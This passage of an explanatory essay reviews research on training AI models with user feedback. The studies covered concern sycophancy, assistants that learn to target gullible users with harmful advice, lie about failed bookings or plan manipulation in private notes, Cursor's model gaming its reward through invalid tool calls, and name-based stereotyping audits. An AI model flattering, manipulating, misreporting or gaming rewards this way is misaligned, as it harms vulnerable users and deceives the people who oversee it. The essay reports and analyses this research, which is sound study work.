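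On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. They still refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest did as well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have seen little wrong.

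Training on new text can damage a model whatever the text's tone, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, terse versions of the same replies. The models trained on cold replies did about as well as the original models, and sometimes better. This suggests that warmth caused the damage, although the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in other ways.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. The researchers trained three smaller models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, and included a version with the original replies, which had not been made warmer or colder. On a test of common misconceptions, one model's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% whether it was trained on the original replies or the warm ones. On several other tests, performance fell more with the original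 replies. The researchers attribute the declines to the mismatch between long training chats and short test questions.

Both findings could be right, because small models may be easier to damage and terse replies may protect accuracy while ordinary ones don't. It remains unclear how much of the harm in the warmth study came from warmth.

Neither experiment closely matches Meta's, because both trained models to imitate text and neither used reactions from real users. Shi and colleagues also ran a small trial closer to Meta's, using reinforcement learning to reward empathy. The model became more empathetic, but it recalled fewer facts, was less honest about its beliefs and was slightly more sycophantic. This was one run of one model, so it is little evidence that Meta's assistant was sycophantic, but it is a reason to test assistants trained on Love reactions for sycophancy.

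Developers can reduce flattery without giving up warmth. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, tried a system prompt that told models to hold their position under pressure and to be warm in proportion to what the user had disclosed. The rate of sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and neither model became worse at acknowledging users' feelings. P[Love] could not have enforced this distinction between warmth and flattery, because it rewarded a warm tone and was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

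## Simulated users who reward harmful advice

Meta's published results for Love reactions were averages over many people, and an average can hide an assistant that behaves well with most users and badly with a few. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could produce such an assistant. When 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the assistant learned to give those users harmful advice and to behave normally with everyone else.

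### Four settings

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. They used another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write roughly 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

In each round of training, the assistant replied to a sample of these openings, and a model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the assistant with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from side-by-side comparisons. They repeated these rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

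| Setting | Openings | The user's situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | Has a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence | To encourage the urge |
| Advice on actions | 25,600 | Is unsure whether to try something risky | To leave out the risks |
| Bookings | 12,800 | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
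| Political questions | 12,800 | Hints at an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model gave almost no harmful answers outside the action-advice setting, though it was already fairly sycophantic about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked for permission to take medication from work and sell it. The trained assistant called her plan "clever" and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

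The booking users marked the assistant down when it admitted an error and rewarded it when it lied because they couldn't see that the booking had failed, not because they wanted bad advice. Anyone could make that mistake, but only some people would thank a therapist for encouraging an addiction.

### Finding the 2%

The researchers therefore split the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. Every user had a short profile listing details such as age, job and character traits, like the notes an assistant might keep in its memory. The profiles of gameable users implied that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, while the other profiles implied independence.

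Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while still giving the others appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as their share of users shrank.

A simple example shows why this behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose 98% of users like sound advice and 2% like harmful advice, and each user gives +1 to the kind they like and −1 to the other. An assistant that gives everyone sound advice scores 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, and one that gives everyone harmful advice scores −0.96. An assistant that gives each group what it likes scores 1, the highest possible. The 98% can't mark down the harmful answers because they never see them.

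The assistant does need to distinguish gameable users from the rest. If q is the chance that a particular user is gameable, a harmful answer scores 2q − 1 on average and a sound one scores 1 − 2q, so the harmful answer scores higher only when q is above one half. When 2% of users are gameable, a clue raises q above one half only if it is more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. The profiles provided such a clue because the researchers had written the traits to match the ratings.

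Williams and Carroll's team also tried less obvious clues. In one version, gameable users' favourite colour was red and other users' was blue, and the assistant learned to target the first group even faster than before. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful. In another version, they removed the profiles and made the groups hard to tell apart. The assistant struggled with only one message to go on but had no trouble over two turns. When the opening messages were identical, it gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

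In these extra tests, however, half the users were gameable, so harmful advice would get more reward on average once a clue made a user even slightly more likely than not to be gameable. The tests show that the assistant could use faint or arbitrary clues, but not that such clues would be enough to find gameable users when they make up only 2% of the total.

### The parallel with ad delivery

This experiment resembles skewed ad delivery more closely than any other assistant experiment so far, because training on feedback led the system to treat users differently. Facebook's auction favoured the users it predicted would react to an ad. Williams and Carroll's assistant gave each user the kind of answer that similar users had rewarded. Both systems used whatever information predicted a reaction, without instructions to divide people up.

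The favourite-colour test also resembles Facebook's Special Ad Audiences, which reproduced skew by sex without using sex as an input. Deleting users' profiles might not stop the targeting, since the conversation can provide the same information.

The researchers divided users by how they gave feedback, not by sex or race, so the result isn't evidence of stereotyping. If one sex rewarded a certain kind of answer more often, the same training could produce a gap between men and women. Otherwise, an auditor who changed only the user's name might find no difference, even if the assistant was harming its most dependent users.

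### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and Carroll's team expected common safety tests to detect their most harmful models, partly because the bad behaviour had spread to situations outside the training set. But even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. When only 2% of the therapy users had been gameable, there was no difference in scores.

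The harm is hard to detect partly because the overall rate averages it across all users. Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers to 1% of all users before training, and afterwards to every user in a 2% minority and still to 1% of the rest. Its overall rate rises only to about 3%, which could look like a minor change. A standard test may miss even that increase because its questions don't come from people who seem dependent on the chatbot, and adding more questions of the same kind would not help.

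Tests with simulated vulnerable users can reveal much more. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes conversations between the companion app Replika and nine simulated users, including people with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and eating disorders. Overall, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, but the rate reached 62.5% when users with eating disorders talked about compensating for what they had eaten. The test doesn't show whether training on feedback caused the harmful replies.

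Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) tested how demographic signals changed what an algorithm recommended. The average effects were close to zero, but 26 of 252 effects for particular types of user were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. A further test confirmed that the effects differed between types of user.

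Williams and Carroll's team showed another AI model conversations like those used in training. It could recognise the harmful therapy and political answers but was less reliable with the subtler booking and action-advice answers. Outside auditors would rarely have such conversations to check.

Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who led the 2024 experiment, later worked on a way for OpenAI to use real conversations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million past ChatGPT conversations by having a new model write the next reply and checking the replies for misbehaviour. Vulnerable users should appear in such a sample about as often as in the traffic it came from, which solves much of the coverage problem. But the researchers report only overall rates, so severe harm to a small group could still look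 like a rare fault.

Reading the assistant's reasoning may not settle the matter either. The 2024 team asked a model trained with simulated users, 10% of them gameable, to write private notes before answering. In these notes, the model almost always defended harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while openly planning to manipulate the user. The researchers caution that such notes may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

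Adding safety examples to the training data and filtering out harmful conversations helped only in part, and sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

### How realistic was the simulation?

The researchers designed the settings to make failures likely. The booking tool always broke down, and users who took a risky action always had a good experience, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. In the therapy setting, every conversation involved a harmful urge, whereas most requests to a real assistant give it no chance to encourage one.

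The training also relied mainly on simulated ratings. OpenAI and Meta combined user reactions with other rewards, which may discourage harmful answers. Real reactions are also scarcer than simulated ones. Meta trained its model to predict Love reactions using 100,000 of them, so a 2% minority who reacted at the usual rate would have supplied about 2,000, mostly in conversations unrelated to harmful urges. That might be too few to teach a model to treat these users differently.

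The 2% result comes from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was small even in 2024 and is now several generations old. The researchers repeated the four settings with Google's Gemma-2 models, though they spent less time tuning that training. Harmful behaviour also increased in these models, up to the largest version with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if most people don't behave like the simulated users, as long as a small, recognisable minority sometimes reward harmful answers. They suggest that real people might do so because they want validation, judge advice before its consequences are clear, or don't see what the assistant did. Some might also do it deliberately to corrupt the model.

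This is a good answer to the objection that few people would thank a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. It is less convincing as a forecast, because those few users must also give the assistant clear enough clues to identify them and enough ratings to learn from. The experiment shows that targeting can emerge from ordinary feedback training, but does not estimate how often this happens in commercial products.

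The researchers didn't try the training on real people because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Slingshot AI similarly declined to release versions of its mental health chatbot that were trained on single signals because of the risk to vulnerable users, according to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*.

Real products provide some circumstantial evidence. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. But these were companion apps, which may attract more vulnerable people.

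### Newer models and real people

Later studies have tested parts of the argument on real people. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8B. One was trained on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after each conversation, and the other on ratings given after the simulated customers had learned more about how the purchase turned out. 200 people then used the assistants to find products that met set requirements, such as a television with 8K resolution.

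| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally until they found out whether the product met their needs. A developer who looked only at the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. As in the booking setting, the assistant could mislead anyone who lacked the facts, so it did not have to identify gullible users. Standard tests again showed only a slight sign of the problem. After training on immediate ratings, the model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 0.685 to 0.700, where lower is better.

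El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Misbehaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour they checked, often from a low starting point. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, but Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the same method. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's 56.2% of the time, so the gains in persuasion extended beyond simulated customers. Each message went to the whole audience and the majority chose the winner, so the training did not reward targeting a minority.

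The coding company Cursor has trained on reactions from real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. At first, the developers discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. In both cases, the model avoided a bad score without completing the task, much like the booking assistant.

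Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users, because people trying to get work done notice when the model fails them. That is plausible for programmers, who can see that their code is missing or broken. But someone who wants encouragement to keep gambling has less protection, because they are pleased to receive it.

Current assistants may already have the ability needed to target users. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) cites research showing that models infer users' traits from conversation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study by Jain and colleagues in which models often agreed more with a user when given a profile of that user from memory.

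In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 models would use a customer's weakness against them. The assistant had hidden instructions from a business to promote an option that the model would not normally recommend. The researchers compared customers whose messages differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." In one case, an airline's assistant used a customer's money troubles as a reason why the customer should take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund.

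Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money troubles to push the business's choice. Across the nine open-source models, the instruction increased this exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for the matched customers, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Customers who said they knew little about the subject fared slightly better than those who said they understood it.

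The study shows that one sentence can be enough for a model to tailor its pressure to a person's weakness. The behaviour isn't universal, since GPT-6.1-sol promoted the business's choice in at most 2.1% of its replies under every version of the instructions. The models were following a business's instructions, so the study doesn't show that user feedback taught them to exploit people.

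## Do people's ratings reward flattery?

Williams and Carroll's simulated users rewarded harmful advice because the researchers set them up to, but real people might not reward it. If people usually prefer a correction to a compliment, training on their ratings should make an assistant less sycophantic, and the argument that such training leads to flattery fails.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic evidence from real preferences on whether people's ratings reward flattery, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers that paid annotators had compared, then used the descriptions to predict which answer the annotators had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of being chosen. But annotators also tended to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's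 chances of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

### How users rated Claude

Paid annotators have little reason to care whether an assistant agrees with the person who wrote the request, but people who bring their own problems may care a great deal. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied such people in *Who's in Charge?* through their conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude.

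They searched for conversations with what they call *disempowerment potential*, meaning that the assistant could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that relatives were spying on them, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write every message in a courtship for the user to copy. Of the three, distortion of beliefs overlaps most with sycophancy. In those conversations, Claude most often validated what the user already thought and rarely made something up.

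The researchers ran an AI classifier over more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or taken on a value judgement that wasn't really theirs. The latter conversations often included signs of regret. In other Claude conversations, users who had sent messages that Claude drafted later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

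People may therefore rate bad advice poorly once they notice the damage. A user who has come to believe in a conspiracy hasn't noticed any damage and is still pleased with the assistant. Similarly, customers marked down the shopping assistant trained on immediate ratings only after they learned what they had bought.

None of this proves that users gave a thumbs-up because the assistant agreed with them. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more challenging reply. Some users may have had good reasons to be pleased, such as getting a well-written break-up message they had asked for. People who confide in an assistant may also rate more generously than people who use it to fix code. The same pattern appears within every topic, which makes this last explanation less likely, but two people discussing the same topic can still have different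 rating habits.

The low ratings for distorted value judgements are the least certain part of the result. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found no evidence that anyone's value judgements had actually been distorted, so the rated examples may be few or misclassified.

### Advice about a user's own conflicts

To find out whether agreement itself earns better ratings, researchers need to vary the agreement and let everything else differ only by chance. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this in two experiments.

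In the first study, 804 people read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Participants imagined themselves as the narrator and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave each person a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as justified or a version that treated it as unjustified.

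The table shows how much higher or lower people's average answers were with the agreeable AI than with the critical one.

| | Written dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People liked the agreeable AI slightly better. Those who discussed their own conflict rated its quality about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Afterwards, they were also about one point more convinced that they were right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

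More than 2,400 people had taken part in the study by the time *Science* published it in 2026, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). Participants called the agreeable and critical versions objective equally often. One reason may be that assistants rarely tell users outright that they are right. When a user admitted spending two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed, a model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

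Users can't penalize flattery that they mistake for a fair assessment. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) complained in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive sycophancy. Cheng and Lee's experiments partly fill that gap and suggest that people often fail to notice sycophancy.

The experiments probably overstate how much people prefer flattery to good advice. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would enjoy eight rounds of such criticism, and participants might have liked a balanced adviser as much as the agreeable one. Also, nobody knew who was at fault in these conflicts, so the agreeable chatbot may sometimes have been right. The written disputes avoid this second problem, and participants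 still rated the agreeable reply higher, but they were judging advice about somebody else's behaviour.

### Checking whether the user was right

A preference for agreement does no harm when the user is right. If someone says Paris is the capital of France, the assistant should agree. Training on ratings encourages sycophancy only if people also reward agreement with claims that need correcting.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* describes an AI grader that a team at Meta built to separate these cases. It first labels the user's claim, using categories such as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested and unverifiable. It then rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly validating it. Together, the label and the rating show whether the answer agrees inappropriately. The grader matched the majority view of three human reviewers in 275 of 299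 cases, although the reviewers were on the research team and had discussed their disagreements before settling their labels.

The team applied the grader to three sets of human preferences. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset behind the 2023 analysis, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena contains votes by people who wrote their own requests. Community Alignment, designed to study differences in values, contains choices by annotators in five countries.

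For each dataset, the researchers calculated an agreement gap: the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other answer, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. A positive gap means that people tended to prefer the more agreeable answer. The table gives the overall gap and the gaps for three kinds of claim, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
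|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small partly because the two answers were often equally agreeable. These ties made up 40% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, 52% in Chatbot Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. Without the ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

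The Meta team concludes that people's preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF, where the gap was much smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. It doesn't fit Chatbot Arena well, because invalid moral claims produced the largest gap there in the team's main breakdown, so voters were especially likely to favour agreement when they were wrong about a moral question.

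Some of these figures may come from small samples. The researchers reported a gap only where they had more than 100 comparisons, and with a sample near that minimum, chance alone could move the gap by 10 points or more. A gap of −2.3 is therefore hard to distinguish from no preference, while +23.4 is hard to dismiss as chance. Even the larger gap might not show a preference for agreement, since the two answers in a Chatbot Arena vote usually come from different models, and an agreeable model could win because it also writes better.

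The importance of the claim had opposite effects in the two datasets with larger gaps. The gap rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A developer who measured the preference for agreement in one dataset could not assume that it would hold in another.

Even if raters reward agreement only when the user is right, a reward model trained on their ratings could score agreement too highly when a user is wrong. If most users in the dataset are right, the model may learn that agreement earns approval without learning that this depends on the facts.

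People may also prefer a sympathetic tone without wanting the assistant to endorse their view. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect, hedged language. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, which would turn comfort into poor advice. According to the Meta team, a later version covered four datasets and found higher rates of sycophancy in preferred answers, but again the differences were small.

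### What a reward model picks up

Ratings affect an assistant only through the models a developer trains on them. Anthropic's researchers therefore also tested whether a reward model gave higher scores to the same kinds of conversation that Claude's users rated higher.

For the 2026 study, Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which a user might, for example, ask an assistant to confirm a dubious claim or make a personal decision for them. They kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and a reward model trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly picked the best. If the reward model strongly favoured disempowering answers, those answers should have become more common among its picks.

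The reward model picked disempowering answers about as often as random selection would. It had not learned the preference that users' thumbs-up ratings seemed to show, but it also did not correct the assistant's existing behaviour. The researchers caution that the AI grader they used to identify disempowering answers was noisy, and that the prompts did not represent ordinary use.

Picking the best of 32 answers also optimises less strongly for a reward model's scores than reinforcement learning does, and the two methods can have opposite effects. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tried both with the reward model for Claude 2. One test asked an assistant to analyse a famous poem that the user had credited to the wrong poet. The assistant repeated the mistake less often when they used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, but more often as Claude 2's reinforcement learning went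 on. The two tests started from different versions of Claude, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Still, we can't tell from the 2026 result what would happen if Anthropic trained Claude with that reward model for longer.

The 2023 team also found that raters can prefer a flattering answer because they can't tell it is false. The team collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that agreed with them or corrected them. Claude 2's reward model preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections that explained the user's mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

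Crowdworkers similarly usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the false beliefs themselves, so vanity can't account for their mistakes. They also weren't allowed to look anything up. Better-informed raters might avoid these mistakes, but they would not help where people know an answer is flattering and like it anyway.

### Flattery that ratings did not cause

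An assistant may be sycophantic before it has learned from anyone's preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The researchers gave every copy three sycophancy tests, covering factual questions, opinions and personal advice.

On average, the models were about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, as they were at the end of training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and the score stayed the same or fell in the other five. The largest late increase came when a final stage of training on automatically checkable tasks added 11.7 points to one model's score on the opinion test.

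Models may learn to agree with users partly from the example answers that developers train them to imitate. The researchers identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that was associated with agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly different training examples produced it. For each model, the four datasets with the highest scores all came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage that uses these example answers.

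This is good evidence that removing preference training would not remove sycophancy, but weaker evidence that preferences are harmless. In all three models, preferred answers scored higher on the internal measure than rejected ones, so the preference data did push in the expected direction. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Much of their fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already been trained on preferences, so they may have acquired a tendency to agree from that data.

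AI judges can introduce sycophancy too. Developers sometimes use a model instead of people to score answers against a written marking guide. The Meta team chose 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude wrote the marking guides from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy, but the guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

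The researchers trained a small Llama model with each guide, and again with a guide that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.88% with the original guides and 36.93% with their opposites. This difference of 2.95 percentage points was up from 0.34 after 10 steps, and it was still growing towards the end of training. A neutral guide produced a rate of 37.89%, so emphasising the chosen values added only about 2 points. All 20 values had an effect in the same direction, but the team had selected them for this purpose. When the team picked 20 values at random, some guides reduced sycophancy.

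A model can become more sycophantic without further training. The Meta team wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit inappropriate agreement with a particular fictional user, and sent them to 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

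Giving the models a different user's profile made little difference, so they were responding to the match between the profile and the message. A long history of personal conversation had a smaller effect than a matching profile, raising inappropriate agreement by roughly 2 points even when the history was someone else's. A history of maths, science and coding questions lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. The matching profile mattered less when a long history separated it from the message.

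These figures make it harder to blame ratings alone for a change like the one in April 2025, when OpenAI also improved ChatGPT's memory. But the users were fictional and the messages invited agreement, so the figures don't show how much memory affects sycophancy in ordinary use.

### Who gives the rating

Cheng and Lee's team think that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already made assistants more sycophantic. The Claude ratings and the Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims support this view. The Meta team and Yang and colleagues think that human preferences are blamed too much, and they can point to the small gaps in annotators' choices and to the sycophancy that models learn before preference training. But even a weak preference for flattery could matter, since training can enlarge a small difference in ratings.

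Much of the disagreement between studies may come from differences in their raters. The people who rated Claude, voted on Chatbot Arena or discussed their own conflicts in the *Science* study were judging replies addressed to them. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were only playing the part of a user, and the Meta team suggests that Community Alignment's annotators may have been thinking more explicitly about values. The agreement gap for invalid moral claims was wide among Chatbot Arena's voters but close to zero among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers and Community Alignment's annotators. This is what we would expect if people mostly enjoy agreement when an assistant endorses their own view.

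If this explanation is right, studies of paid annotators understate the risk of training on thumbs-up ratings and Love reactions. Users may differ from annotators partly in wanting to be told they are right.

The explanation still needs a direct test. The three datasets differ in their requests and in the models that answered them, and either difference could have produced the pattern. None of these studies had both the person who made a request and an uninvolved annotator rate the same answers.

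## Stereotyping by user name and dialect

Users may differ from annotators in what they reward, and they may also differ from one another. An assistant that can tell groups of users apart could then learn to answer them differently, much as Facebook's delivery system showed lumber jobs mainly to men. Researchers have looked for such differences in answers by changing the user's name or the dialect of the request.

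### How ratings could teach a stereotype

Suppose Ashley and Brian ask an assistant, in the same words, to suggest a career. The reward model scores each possible answer, and its input includes the user's name. Whether training moves the two users' answers apart depends on this quantity:

gap = [r(Ashley, nursing) − r(Ashley, engineering)] − [r(Brian, nursing) − r(Brian, engineering)].

If nursing scores half a point higher than engineering for Ashley and half a point lower for Brian, the gap between the two names is one point. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that nursing would win 62% of comparisons with engineering for Ashley and 38% for Brian, so training on those scores would push the assistant towards suggesting nursing to Ashley and engineering to Brian.

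This can happen without anyone being prejudiced. Women and men may have given a thumbs-up to different suggestions, just as they may click on different job ads. Users can't correct the difference with a thumbs-down, because Brian never sees the answer Ashley gets.

Two other patterns in the scores would leave the gap at zero. If everyone prefers nursing, the assistant will suggest nursing to everyone. And if people called Ashley rate every answer more generously, training won't favor one answer over another.

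### Changing only the name

In October 2024, OpenAI published a large audit of how ChatGPT responds to users' names. The audit, described in OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, examined *first-person fairness*, or how bias affects the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research had studied what the company calls *third-person fairness*, which concerns people whom institutions use AI to help judge, such as job applicants. Names are a natural place to start because people often share theirs when asking for help with an email.

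The researchers took real requests covering 66 tasks and had ChatGPT answer each one for users with different first names, which suggested two genders and four races. Auditors of job ads had to find two employers with similar vacancies, but auditors of a chatbot can repeat an identical request as often as they like. They need many requests because a model's wording is partly random, so even the same person may get two different answers.

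The researchers used a second language model to judge whether differences between the answers reflected a harmful stereotype. Its judgements matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time on gender, but less often on race.

Harmful gender stereotypes appeared at a rate below 0.1% overall. The researchers found no difference in answer quality between groups. The highest rate, above 2%, came from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, when users asked it to write a story. Stories leave more room for stereotypes than a request to fix a spreadsheet formula, because the model can choose the hero's sex, job and temperament.

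A low average can hide a high rate of stereotyping in one task, such as story writing. If one of 66 tasks had a rate of 2% and the other 65 had a rate of 0.05%, the average would be about 0.08%. A person who uses ChatGPT mainly for bedtime stories would encounter stereotypes far more often than that.

The results on race are less certain than those on gender. When harmful stereotypes are this rare, a grader that misses a few of them, or flags a few harmless answers, can change the measured rate a lot.

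These percentages also aren't comparable to the skew in ad delivery, because Ali and colleagues counted everyone who saw an ad, whether or not the imbalance hurt anyone, while OpenAI's rate includes only differences that the grader considered harmful. OpenAI's researchers also found subtle but systematic differences in how ChatGPT answered different groups.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

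OpenAI also compared its models before and after reinforcement learning. Bias was 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards.

In ChatGPT, the models that had been through more optimisation stereotyped less, which does not fit the expectation that chat assistants will repeat the history of ad delivery. If optimising for approval generally strengthened stereotypes, the models should have become more biased at this stage. Imana and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Facebook's job ads. The gender gap shrank when they stopped asking the platform for responses, which suggests that more optimisation meant more skew.

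But reinforcement learning combines many rewards, and OpenAI's comparison measures their combined effect. Annotators working from guidelines may mark down a stereotyped answer, and safety rewards may do the same. Either could outweigh user ratings that favor stereotyped answers. Suppose training reduced a model's rate of harmful stereotypes from 1.2% to 0.2%, but would have reduced it to 0.1% without user ratings. The ratings would have doubled the final rate, yet the before-and-after comparison would show a sixfold reduction.

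The dates make it even harder to apply the result to user ratings. OpenAI published the audit six months before the April 2025 update, so the models it tested may not have been trained with the thumbs reward.

The comparison shows that feedback training doesn't have to make stereotypes worse, and that a developer's other rewards can reduce them substantially, but it doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings.

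### The same test on newer models

OpenAI runs a harder version of the name test on new models. In its GPT-5.5 system card, published in April 2026, OpenAI describes a short conversation in which the user gives a name, the assistant uses it in a greeting, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." The test has over 600 requests, all chosen because GPT-4o-mini often gave biased answers to similar ones. GPT-4o grades the harmful differences between answers to typically male and typically female names.

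OpenAI considers these requests about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate how often biased answers would differ between men and women in normal use. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.0100 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.0101 |

A score of 0.0112 corresponds to about 11% on the difficult requests and an estimated 1.1% in ordinary use. The 1.1% isn't comparable to the 2024 average, though it is more than ten times as high. The estimate depends heavily on dividing by ten, which is a round number, and OpenAI picked the requests for their tendency to produce bias.

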